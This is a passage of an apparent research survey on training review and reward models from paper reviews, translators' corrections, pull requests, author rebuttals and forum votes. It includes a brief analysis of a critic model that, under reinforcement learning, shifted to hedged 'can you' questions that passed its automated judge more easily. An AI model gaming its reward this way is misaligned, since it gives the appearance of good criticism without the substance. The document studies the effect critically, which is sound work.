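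If that's right, the lesson applies to this way of fine-tuning, not to imitation in general. Training on a mixture of paper reviews, code reviews and ordinary instructions might have avoided most of the loss. Reading the fine-tuned model's comments on code would show whether they were wrong, irrelevant or just badly formatted. Running reinforcement learning directly on the base model would show whether the first stage was necessary.

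### What the model learned, and from whom

The transfer results may largely reflect GPT-5.4's standards for good criticism, so they are weak evidence that reviewers' expertise carries over to other fields. A language model wrote 73% of the vetted points, so the fine-tuning stage mostly trained the model to imitate machine-written criticism. GPT-5.4 also selected the points to include, supplied the judgements used to train the soundness checker, and graded the results.

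In an additional experiment, Ryu and colleagues repeated the training with the same small model as the soundness checker, but before it had learned from GPT-5.4. Its judgements then had almost no correlation with GPT-5.4's. With the same papers and reference points, F1 fell from 45.1 to 19.7, only slightly above the 16.6 from fine-tuning alone. Most of the improvement therefore required a checker that had learned from GPT-5.4. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4's standard is wrong, since a checker that can't judge soundness would fail under any standard.

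The model's style also suggests that it adapted to its judges. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its points contained the words "can you", which almost never appeared after fine-tuning, and 42% contained "but it is unclear that". Some contained both. Points with either phrase were more likely to pass the soundness check. A request for evidence contains few claims, so it is less likely to include a false premise than a statement that the evidence is missing. Some of these requests are good criticism, and one of Ryu and colleagues' examples is a request for a specific measurement that the paper's argument needs. But a model can also use questions to avoid making definite claims. The reward encouraged the model to write such questions, though several groups that filtered code review comments would have discarded many of them as noise.

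The strongest evidence that the model learned something more general comes from the contracts and the code. The planted legal conflicts and the human code comments did not depend on GPT-5.4's labels for ICLR papers, so the model couldn't have improved at matching them just by fitting those labels. GPT-5.4 did decide what counted as a match, but that is a narrower judgement than deciding whether a criticism is good. Most plausibly, the reward taught the model habits useful in many kinds of review, such as covering more of the text and making specific objections. It could have learned these from human reviews, machine-written reviews or the judges. Training one model with only human-written reference points and another with only machine-written ones would help to show how much the human reviewers contributed.

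In the first of two checks on the grading, Ryu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different company, grade the ICLR test again. PaperCritic's F1 was almost unchanged at 44.4, while DeepSeek's and Claude's fell to about 33. The result doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.4 as the final grader. The check doesn't rule out mistakes that both graders share, and Ryu and colleagues report no second grading for the transfer tests.

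Seven AI researchers each compared PaperCritic's and DeepSeek's reviews of one paper, without knowing which model wrote which. Five preferred PaperCritic's, but if the two models were equally good, five or more would still do so about 23% of the time. Each researcher also picked the five best points from the two reviews combined, and 19 of the 35 were PaperCritic's, which is close to half. PaperCritic's reviews also tend to be longer, and people often rate longer reviews more highly. Keeping up with DeepSeek is impressive for such a small model, but these seven comparisons don't show that PaperCritic is better. The researchers judged only reviews of ICLR papers, so no human has confirmed the gains on code, contracts or stories.

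## Training experiments that use the author's response

The judges that trained PaperCritic decided whether a criticism was good by comparing it with the paper. Often the person who received the criticism revised the work or wrote back. Their response is further evidence, because it shows how they understood the criticism and whether it helped them.

The author's response can also restore missing context. Suppose the programmer who received the comment "same problem here" had replied, "Fixed, an empty file now raises an error, as in the parser." A developer who collected the reply with the comment could tell what the reviewer wanted without the discussion from March. The revised code alone wouldn't show which of its changes the reviewer had asked for.

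### Edits and corrected translations

Schick and colleagues trained the editing model in *PEER* (2022) on Wikipedia's edit histories. Each edit summary served as a plan, and the model learned to make the edit that followed. Because many summaries are missing or explain very little, the researchers also trained a model called PEER-Explain to write synthetic plans for existing edits, which they used as training data. For kinds of writing with no public edit history, a model called PEER-Undo generated earlier drafts from finished texts, which supplied synthetic edits.

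A plan written after an edit can only describe what the edit shows. If an editor deletes a sentence, it may have been false or just off topic, and the plan PEER-Explain generates may give the wrong reason.

Researchers seem to have done little since then with editors' notes or tracked changes, perhaps because publishers rarely release marked-up manuscripts. *Reviser* (2026) trains a model to write by inserting and deleting text and moving a cursor, but its editing histories are artificial. In an earlier version, a program created them by randomly deleting pieces of a finished text and moving the cursor until nothing was left, then reversing the steps. A model can learn the mechanics of editing from these histories, but they contain no editor's opinion of the text.

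Translation offers much better data, because translators routinely correct machine output before a company publishes it. Developers usually train on the corrected text and throw the machine's version away. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, kept both and treated them as a preference pair, with the corrected text as the preferred version. Earlier research had found that people are unreliable when they choose between two plausible translations. A translator who corrects a text doesn't have to make that choice, because they write the second version to improve on the first.

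The usual way to train on such pairs without a separate reward model is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It calculates a score for each text from the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to text y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets the scale. DPO then puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the preferred text win. Berger and colleagues used a relative of DPO called IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two texts. In their data the corrected text always wins, so DPO would keep trying to widen the gap.

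There were 7,000 training examples for English to German and 9,290 for English to Russian. The table covers test examples where a translator changed the machine's translation, and shows how often each model gave the corrected version a higher average probability than the original.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Imitating the corrected text | 61.7% | 57.2% |
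| Preference pairs only | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Imitation, then preference pairs | 69.9% | 63.0% |

The German gains from preference training are large enough to be convincing. A variant of the last method reached 68.4% for Russian, but none of the Russian gains on the test set was statistically significant. Translators had left 57% of the Russian training examples unchanged, so those pairs contained no preference for the model to learn.

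Imitating the corrected translation helped less because it shares most of its words with the faulty machine translation. As the model learned to produce the corrected version, it also became more likely to produce the faulty one, which it had never seen in training. Training on preference pairs prevented the two probabilities from rising together. Combining both methods also gave the best results on automatic measures of translation quality, but even the best German model was still more likely to produce the machine translation than the corrected one in 30% of cases.

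### Merged code changes

A pull request also ends with a response, because the project either merges the change or doesn't. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, turned merged changes into editing exercises. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and found that 38% contained no changes to core source code, 25% seemed to involve bots, and 24.5% had never been merged or approved. Removing these and other unsuitable examples left 3.05 million. They trained on 2.0 million of those, leaving out very large changes and limiting the number from each project.

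For each change, they reconstructed the files before and after it. They then wrote the change as a series of replacements, each containing the new code and just enough of the old code to show where it goes. A program applied the replacements to the old files and discarded any example whose replacements didn't reproduce the new files exactly.

Pull request descriptions often leave out the problem being solved. A programmer may write only "Fixes #123", which refers to a bug report stored elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues restored this missing context by looking up the bug reports and adding their text to the training examples.

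A comparison using only the Python examples tested how much the bug reports helped. With them, the trained model solved 27.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in which software tests check each fix. Without them, it solved 25.7%. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, the figures were 22.3% and 20.4%. The differences are about ten tasks and six tasks, so either could be chance, but both results were higher with the bug reports.

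A model trained with the full method, on all twelve programming languages, solved 30.6% of the 500 tasks, compared with 20.4% for a model trained on a similar amount of more conventionally prepared GitHub data. This much larger gain combines the effects of the bug reports, the stricter filtering and the new format. The scores are low by current standards, but the comparison between kinds of training data is fair because every model started from the same 32-billion-parameter base.

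These results are about writing code, not criticising it. The average pull request in the training set had about two comments, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure what the comments contributed. Sphinx instead uses merged code to generate comments.

### Sorting review points by the reply

Rebuttals are more closely tied to criticism, because authors usually answer reviewers point by point. In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used rebuttals to decide which criticisms a model should prefer. They took the reviews of 4,825 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and split the listed weaknesses and questions into single points, using GPT-5 where reviewers hadn't already numbered them. They then matched each point to the passage of the rebuttal that answered it. The automatic matching had an F1 of 0.91 on 944 matches that two annotators checked by hand. GPT-5 also sorted the 75,542 replies into five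 groups.

| Authors' reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Describes a change already made | 44.3% |
| Gives a specific plan for a change | 10.0% |
| Makes a vague promise | 2.7% |
| Defends the paper and changes nothing | 41.1% |
| Deflects or reframes the criticism | 1.8% |

Wu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to imitate 13,300 of the review points. Given a paper and a topic, such as experiments or writing, the model produced one criticism on that topic. They then trained it with DPO on 21,822 preference pairs. Both points in a pair concerned the same paper and topic, and the preferred point was the one whose reply was higher in the table. In 45% of the pairs, the preferred point had led to a completed change, and the authors had argued against the other.

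Three experienced reviewers rated the criticisms generated for 50 papers. On a five-point scale for how easy a criticism was to act on, the average rose from 3.28 after imitation to 3.46 after preference training, a small but statistically significant gain. GPT-5 scored 3.38, which isn't reliably different. Ratings of overall helpfulness barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.26, and GPT-5 did significantly better at 4.47. Training on the authors' reactions therefore made the criticisms easier to act on, but the raters didn't find them more helpful overall.

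*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) counted a reviewer's point as successful if the reviewed paper's authors agreed in their reply that it was valid and promised to act on it, either by revising the paper or by leaving the matter for future work. GPT-4.1 judged whether each point met these two conditions, using reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful review points from 6,000 papers, then used DPO with two kinds of pairs. Some pairs contrasted a set of review points with another set in which fewer had succeeded. For the others, GPT-5 mini damaged a successful point in one way, for example by making it vague or adding a false claim about the paper. These artificial pairs don't depend on whether an author gave in, because the damage itself makes the second version worse.

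To test the models, Mun and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to predict authors' replies, and used GPT-5 mini to filter out poor comments. The predicted success rate rose from 8.0% before training to 9.2% after imitation and 14.7% after DPO, compared with 45.8% for GPT-5.2.

The predictor, however, was less accurate than a rule that calls every comment valid. It classified 71.7% of the 1,000 real comments in its test set correctly, while the rule would have scored 86.4%, because authors had accepted 864 of them. The predictor may still help to rank comments, since its training data contained equal numbers of accepted and rebutted ones, but its scores are a poor estimate of the share of a model's comments that authors would accept.

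The labels behind it are also uncertain. Two of the researchers agreed in 87% of 111 cases on whether authors had accepted a comment, but kappa was 0 because almost every answer was yes. The check supports the claim that authors usually accept criticism, but it gives little evidence that the labels correctly identify the criticisms authors rejected. Preference training needs examples of both accepted and rejected criticism.

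A small study with people is more persuasive. Thirteen researchers judged comments on their own papers and agreed with 58% of those from the DPO model, compared with 42% from the original Qwen3-8B and 72% from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With about 65 comments from each model, the DPO model's gain in agreement over the original wasn't statistically significant, but its gains in specificity and helpfulness were.

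### Rewriting the review with the reply in hand

*ActReview* uses rebuttals to rewrite reviewers' criticism. In its pipeline, GPT-5.4 reads a reviewer's criticism and the authors' reply, then writes a statement of the fault and suggestions that specify what to revise, where, how and with what result. For example, a reviewer might have written only that the paper doesn't explain why its two components work together. If the authors replied with an experiment that removes each component in turn, the rewritten review can ask for that experiment.

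The model trained on these examples is never given the reply, and GPT-5.4 has to write as if the paper had just arrived. Automatic filters reject text that mentions the rebuttal or a revised paper, describes what the authors have already done, or nearly copies their words. They also reject suggestions that are too vague. GPT-5.4 gets one more attempt at each rejected example, and the pipeline drops the example if that attempt also fails.

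Two annotators audited 500 of the finished examples and, after a third person settled their disagreements, accepted 84.8%. Their agreement before that was good (kappa 0.78). The rewritten text preserved the reviewer's concern in 93.2% of cases and avoided referring to the rebuttal in 97.6%. The most common failure, in 13.6% of cases, was a suggestion that the authors' reply didn't clearly support.

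A review can pass this leakage check and still contain knowledge that the reviewer lacked. The authors knew which experiments they had the resources to run and, by the time they replied, often knew the results. Someone who had read only the paper might have thought of several reasonable tests, but the test requested in the rewritten review is the one the authors chose. Because the model has to produce that request from the paper alone, it can only guess, as with the agreement from March, and training rewards it for guessing confidently.

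There is some evidence of this effect. Annotators examined 175 reviews from each of several systems and counted how many presented one possible fix as the only acceptable one. After imitation training, ActReview's model did this in 19.4% of reviews. A second stage of training with rubric rewards lowered the rate to 17.1%, still well above GPT-5.1 at 5.7% and Gemini at 10.3%. The researchers suspect that the training data encourages this and suggest rewarding conditional wording. Their comparison doesn't include a model trained on the original reviews, so it can't confirm the cause.

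The same reviews provide the best evidence that the method helps. They cover 50 papers from 2025 and 2026 that weren't in the training data, and the researchers built this test without using rebuttals. Annotators scored each review from 0 to 2 without knowing which system had written it.

| System | The fault is real | The advice is technically correct | The fix is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.23 |
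| Gemini | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.39 |
| ActReview, imitation only | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
| ActReview, both stages | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.70 |

An 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.1 at identifying real faults and did much better at explaining how to fix them. A rebuttal should help with explaining fixes, because it mostly adds information about them.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the rebuttals. Training on rewritten reviews instead of the originals raised the similarity between the model's suggestions and the reference suggestions from 66.7 to 84.1. But the reference suggestions also came from rebuttals, which favours the model trained on rewritten reviews. It would have been fairer to have annotators score both models on the 175 newer cases.

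The researchers also checked whether the model merely repeats what authors typically say. They picked 50 cases in which the authors' reply was incomplete or inadequate. The model's advice went further than the authors' reply in 46% of them, proposed a different and better remedy in 20%, and proposed something unsupported in 6%. The remaining 28% fell into a category for replies that were already sufficient, so some of the cases were probably not as hard as intended.

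### When compliance isn't agreement

Authors write rebuttals to people who are about to judge their paper. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) estimates that rebuttals improve the rank of roughly one in five top papers, mostly those with borderline scores. An author with borderline scores therefore has a good reason to run an experiment they consider pointless if it might win over a reviewer.

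Author surveys suggest that some of authors' agreement with reviewers is tactical. In surveys at PLDI 2015, a programming-languages conference, only 44% of authors agreed that their reviews were constructive and professional, and 41% thought their reviewers had enough expertise, according to *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). Yet ICLR authors accepted 86% of the comments in Mun and colleagues' test set. This gap makes it risky to read a polite rebuttal as an honest opinion, though it doesn't measure insincerity, because the conferences and questions differ and a rude review can contain valid points.

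Authors can also promise revisions in a rebuttal and never make them, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI's role in research. RbtAct partly accounts for this by ranking completed changes above planned ones, but GoodPoint counts a promise as a success.

An author's response can be a useful signal of whether a criticism is right, even if authors comply with some wrong criticisms to please the reviewers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of criticisms are right, and that authors comply with 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 86% of the criticisms they comply with are right, compared with 50% of those they resist. If a preference pair contains one of each, there is a 50% chance that only one of the two is right, and in those cases the label is correct six times out of seven. In the other half of the pairs, both criticisms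 are right or both are wrong, so the label can only reflect something other than correctness.

Whether an author acts on a comment often depends on how easy the request is. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) reports that authors changed their manuscripts in response to 82% of reviewers' comments. They made the change every time a reviewer asked for language editing, but only 37% of the time when a reviewer suggested alternative or additional analyses. A model trained on these reactions without information about the type of comment would learn to request language editing.

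RbtAct guards against this by comparing only points on the same topic. Wu and colleagues also show that authors made or specifically planned a change for 51% of points about substance, such as experiments and theory, compared with 72% of points about writing and presentation. Their training data therefore contains plenty of serious criticism. But requests on the same topic can require very different amounts of work. Requests to describe the dataset more clearly and to repeat the whole study on new data both count as points about experiments, but authors are probably far more likely to comply with the first.

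Sound criticism can also be ranked lower because nobody can fix the problem it identifies. If a proof rests on a false assumption, the authors can't repair it in a few days, and they may defend the paper for lack of a better option. RbtAct would then label a trivial correction to another proof as the better criticism. The test set for ActReview excludes such cases, since its annotators kept only criticisms that the authors had answered with a concrete revision. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out irreparable flaws and basic disputes about novelty. Editors deciding whether to publish often care most about these points, even though the authors can do little about them.

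Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rebuttals include strategic promises, but they expect a large dataset to contain enough signal. More data would average out random errors, such as an author overlooking a comment, but it wouldn't remove a consistent preference for requests that take little work. Mun and colleagues rely on their artificially damaged comments and quality filter to limit the problem, and suggest using expert audits or the authors' actual revisions in future. Checking revisions would expose broken promises, but it wouldn't identify pointless experiments that authors carried out in full.

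Their study of 13 researchers suggests another check. Those researchers had no reviewer to please, so they could freely reject a comment. A developer could ask authors the same questions about their real reviews, privately and after the decision, to see how often they had complied without agreeing, and then estimate how far to trust the public replies. The private answers would still be only the authors' opinions, and Goldberg and colleagues found that authors tend to rate favourable reviews more highly.

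## Training experiments with forum votes and corrections

People who vote on a stranger's forum answer usually have nothing to gain from it, whereas authors have reasons to please the reviewers who will decide on their work. If a site's terms allow it, a developer can make a preference pair from any two answers to the same question with different vote counts, without paying an annotator.

### Votes as a first stage of training

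Askell and colleagues hoped that forum data would reduce the number of comparisons that had to be made specifically for training a reward model. Between general language training and training on those comparisons, they added a stage in which the model learned from 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that reverted suspected vandalism, with the restored text labelled as better.

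Each Stack Exchange answer received the score

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer.

Two answers formed a pair only if their scores differed. Answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both scored 7, so they couldn't form a pair unless the asker had accepted one of them. Answers with one and three upvotes could be paired because they scored 1 and 2.

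The researchers then fine-tuned the models on small sets of comparisons covering summaries, endings of short passages, and moral judgements. With 500 comparisons, the forum stage significantly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, the large models still benefited, though less. Few of these tasks resemble a Stack Exchange answer or a vandalised encyclopedia page, so the large models must have learned something fairly general.

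Askell and colleagues replaced each pair in which answer A had beaten answer B with two new pairs. One trained the model to prefer A labelled "good" to A labelled "bad", and the other trained it to prefer B labelled "bad" to B labelled "good". Compared with training on the original pairs, this raised accuracy on the next task by about five percentage points with 500 comparisons and two with 5,000. They think that a model trained on the original pairs learns a detailed ranking and has to unlearn parts of it for the next task. An experiment with 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order supports this. Learning a slightly scrambled order first helped a model learn the real one, but learning a heavily scrambled order first was worse than starting from nothing.

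Training only on which answer won also transferred badly. When the model was later trained on more than a small number of comparisons, it did worse than a model that had skipped the forum stage. Forum training helped when the model also learned to reproduce the better answer in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that the votes alone taught the model trivial features, such as length and how often certain words appear.

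### WorldPM and 15 million pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models keep improving as the number of votes grows. For each forum post, they randomly picked two replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with the higher net vote as better. On Stack Exchange, they counted the asker's acceptance of a reply as one more upvote.

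They first trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows how often each copy picked the better of two responses on five sets of tests, where guessing would score about 50%. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, chose the labels in the first set. The second has questions with known answers. GPT-4 made the labels for RMB, and people checked them. The last two sets mix chat, reasoning and safety. ArmoRM is an existing open reward model.

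| Test | Quora | Reddit | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Known answers | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange was the best forum on every test and beat ArmoRM on two of them, although its users were not voting on chatbot responses.

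The surprising result is in the mathematics column, where a model trained only on votes for mathematical answers judged general conversation about as well as one trained on the whole site. Wang and colleagues conclude that people in one forum community prefer the same things whatever the topic. The table supports this, because training on Reddit, which covers a huge range of topics, gave much worse results. How a community votes seems to matter more than what it discusses, at least for these tests. But the model had already learned about other subjects from its general training, so the votes may have taught it to score answers highly when it could already recognise them as correct and complete. Similarly, training on machine-learning papers improved PaperCritic's comments on contracts.

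Training on pairs with a larger vote gap raised the RewardBench score but lowered the RM-Bench score. Pairs that differed by one or two votes produced scores of 79.9 on RewardBench and 75.2 on RM-Bench, while pairs that differed by eleven or more produced 85.2 and 71.1. A developer who kept only the pairs with large gaps would discard many useful ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs that a strong reward model ranked differently from the voters. This barely changed the RewardBench score for Stack Exchange, from 84.4 to 84.9, but raised Quora's from 69.0 to 85.4. Quora's votes therefore seem to include many useful comparisons among misleading ones, although some of the gain must have come from the filtering model itself, which was about ten times the size of the model being trained.

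Wang and colleagues then trained a model on only the Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. It chose the worse response on RewardBench about four times out of five. They don't take this as proof that the rejected votes were mistakes. They argue that such filtering reproduces the filter's preferences, and that a model should learn from the contradictions between voters. The experiment can't show whether the rejected votes were mistakes, because selecting every pair on which the voters contradicted the filter creates a dataset that teaches the opposite of the filter's preferences. A model trained on it would do badly wherever the filter does well, even if many of the votes were reasonable.

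### What improved with more votes

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They measured the average loss on each test:

loss = −ln P(the better response wins),

where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that gives the better response a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 73% has a loss of 0.31.

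On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as fluent answers that contained a factual error or missed the point, the loss fell steadily as the data grew, for every size of model. It roughly followed a power law, so each doubling cut it by about the same percentage. On the six tests with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, the smallest model didn't improve on any, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the largest improved on all of them.

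The loss soon stopped falling on tests of subjective preference, and rose on some of them. This happened whether the labels came from Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues suggest that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model picked the better forum answer about 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. It had mostly learned to pick long answers. With more data, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first, so its choices depended less on length. If the people or models who labelled a test favoured long, heavily formatted responses, a reward model that has stopped favouring them will score lower.

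They tested this by fitting a combined score to each test's labels,

R = α · D + β · Z,

where D is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and Z measures their differences in length and in the use of lists, headings and bold text. If the labels favour long responses, the second term can account for that, and the first shows what the reward model adds. The correction made a substantial difference on the Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training, as the explanation predicts.

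But style can't be the whole explanation. The correction hardly changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, where more votes hadn't helped either. Even after the correction, results on the subjective tests didn't improve steadily with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. Some of the labels are also wrong. In one Arena example, the visitor preferred a false proof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The other response gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The reward model scored the counterexample higher.

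Wang and colleagues also used the forum-trained models as a starting point for training on purpose-made comparisons. With about 7,000 comparisons, starting from forum votes raised the largest model's accuracy at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems from 69.9% to 77.2%. With about 800,000, it raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%. On one of the programming tests, the gains were 8.6 and 1.3 points respectively. As in Askell and colleagues' experiments, forum votes helped most when other data was scarce.

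Finally, they used reward models with and without the forum stage to train a language model by reinforcement learning. They report gains of 4% to 8% on their company's private tests. The gains in programming (7.9 points), following instructions (5.0) and creative writing (4.6) are within that range, but those in mathematics (2.3) and open-ended questions (1.1) are below it. On three public tests the gains were small. An AI judge scored the private tests, so people might not notice the improvement.

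### Forum votes compared with synthetic ratings

A year earlier, forum votes had looked much less useful. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a 13-billion-parameter model on 14 sets of preference pairs and tested what the models wrote rather than how well they scored other people's writing. The table shows five of their results, all from models trained with DPO. The overall average also covers factual knowledge, reasoning and safety.

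| Preference data | Pairs | Coding | Truthfulness | Following instructions | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 (web forums) | 500,000 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 158,530 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 60,908 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

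Training on half a million Stack Exchange pairs raised the model's overall average by one point. Training on UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated several qualities of each response separately, raised it by more than four points with an eighth as many pairs. Training on Stack Exchange votes made the model worse at programming, even though programming is the site's biggest subject.

The training method explains part of this loss. Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a reward model scores the model's own attempts. With the same 60,908 Stack Exchange pairs, the coding score was 42.4 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. DPO adjusts the model towards well-liked forum answers, but an answer that explains a bug to the person who asked may be a poor example for a model that has to write programs that pass tests. PPO uses the votes only to help judge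 programs the model wrote itself. Even after PPO, the overall average was only 57.3, compared with 62.2 for UltraFeedback.

Both results can hold because votes can be a poor substitute for purpose-made comparisons and still be good preparation for training on them. Ivison and colleagues used votes as a substitute, while Wang and colleagues got their practical gains by training on votes first and purpose-made comparisons afterwards. Scale also matters, as Wang and colleagues used up to 30 times as many Stack Exchange pairs, and only their largest model improved on every test with known answers.

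The tests also measure different abilities, and a reward model that judges answers better doesn't always train a language model to write better ones. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture that added Stack Exchange and other data. The mixture raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with the mixed-data reward model averaged 61.6, slightly less than the 62.2 averaged by the model trained with the UltraFeedback reward model. Stack Exchange's high RewardBench score in the WorldPM experiments is therefore weak evidence that votes would make a chatbot better. The comparison of reinforcement learning with and without the forum stage is more relevant, but it covers only one language model.

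### What a vote measures besides quality

Net votes depend on how many people saw an answer as well as on how much they liked it. If 1,000 people read an early answer and 3% upvote it, while 200 people read a later answer and 10% upvote it, the early answer gets 30 votes and the later one gets 20, even though the later one's readers were more than three times as likely to upvote it. If the site shows popular answers first, the early answer then gets even more readers. A developer can reduce this problem by using only pairs in which the later answer has more votes, but this discards many pairs.

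Posting time may do less harm than this example suggests, because the reward model is given only the text. If timing is unrelated to the wording, it only adds random errors to the labels. Suppose readers with equal exposure to both answers would prefer one of them 90% of the time, and timing reverses 30% of the labels at random. That answer is then labelled the better one 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so a model can still learn the right order, though it needs more data. But quick answers are probably shorter on average, and if so, the model could learn to favour short answers merely because they tend to be posted earlier.

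A feature that attracts votes and is visible in the text causes a more lasting problem, because the model learns it more strongly with more data. Jokes are an obvious example, since a funny reply on Reddit can easily get more votes than a correct one. Askell and colleagues used only forums they considered high quality, but these included one for jokes about everyday thoughts and another for writing stories. Length is harder to deal with. Longer answers on Stack Exchange get slightly more votes, but Wang and colleagues point out that they often took more effort and may be better. Removing the effect of length could also remove some of the effect of quality.

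In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such influences. One of their tasks was to predict which stories got many upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both first-person stories and more votes, so a model could wrongly learn that readers like the first person. The researchers had language models list features that predicted votes, then used statistical tests and another language model to decide which features were unrelated to quality.

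They measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Removing the influence of up to 70 such features lowered their best model's AUC from 0.79 to about 0.74, so roughly a sixth of its advantage over chance came from something other than quality. That share is modest, but it includes only the influences they identified.

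### Written corrections on forums

Forum members also explain what is wrong with an answer, and these corrections resemble code review comments more closely than votes do. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to use them, trained a 7-billion-parameter critic model on text from Stack Exchange and 16 of Reddit's more serious question-and-answer forums. It treated each post as a question, each direct reply as an answer, and each reply to an answer as a possible critique.

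Good questions and answers were easy to find, but many of the replies to answers were jokes or further questions. The researchers kept replies that contained phrases such as "you're right" or "beg to differ", and replies after which the author had edited the answer. The edits can reveal useful corrections however politely they were phrased, including some that a phrase search would miss. For example, the comment "this fails on an empty file" identifies a fault without stating any disagreement.

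The votes then served as a check on accuracy. A reply that called an answer wrong had to score above 2 and higher than the answer. For replies that suggested improvements to a mostly correct answer, the rules aimed to keep cases where readers had approved of both the answer and the suggestions. The filter also removed links, images and offensive language, and kept only the highest-scoring critique of each post.

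One surviving critique begins "You are obviously wrong", corrects a claim about which version of Internet Explorer would support a feature, and ends by asking someone to kill the browser. The correction is useful and self-explanatory, unlike "same problem here", but most developers wouldn't want a model to imitate its tone. The vote rule also favours corrections of answers that readers already disliked. If a popular answer contains a subtle mistake that only one expert noticed, the correction is unlikely to get more votes than the answer.

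The researchers combined this forum data with 1,317 critiques from paid annotators, who saw the correct answer while they wrote, for a total of only about 8,000 training examples. They describe the forum critiques as more varied and informative than the annotators', but less formal. When they kept all the forum data and added about 100, 600 or 1,300 of the annotators' critiques, GPT-4's ratings of the resulting models rose with the number added.

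Adding annotators' critiques to forum critiques therefore helped, but the experiment can't show which kind is better. To compare them, the researchers would have needed to train one model on the annotators' critiques alone and another with extra forum critiques in place of the annotators'. The annotators' critiques also had a clean format, which a judge might prefer.

Human raters preferred Shepherd's critiques to ChatGPT's about half the time. Shepherd gave detailed, useful advice more often, but it also more often misjudged whether an answer was correct. In one example, it called a reasonable description of a frog's diet inaccurate. Forum data may have encouraged such mistakes, because people mostly reply to an answer when they have something to add or correct. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models, but a developer who collects corrections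 today would face the same imbalance.

### Preferences that stated criteria miss

Votes and other verdicts may also contain information that written criticism leaves out. Spangher and colleagues tested this with 2.8 million texts and about 317 million existing human judgements of them, such as merged code changes, accepted papers, prizes, citations and upvotes. Their 42 prediction tasks cover software, mathematics, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour.

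For each task they compared three ways of predicting the verdict:

- A set of programs checks features of the text that code can measure, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass.
- A set of written criteria is added to the programs, and a language model scores each text on criteria such as whether every step of a proof is justified.
- A language model trains on the texts and the verdicts themselves, and also receives the scores from the programs and criteria.

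The last of these can learn anything in the text that predicts the verdict, whether or not anyone could describe it. The share of preference that people or models can put into words is then

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model had an AUC of 0.792, so the criteria accounted for about 57% of the full model's improvement over chance.

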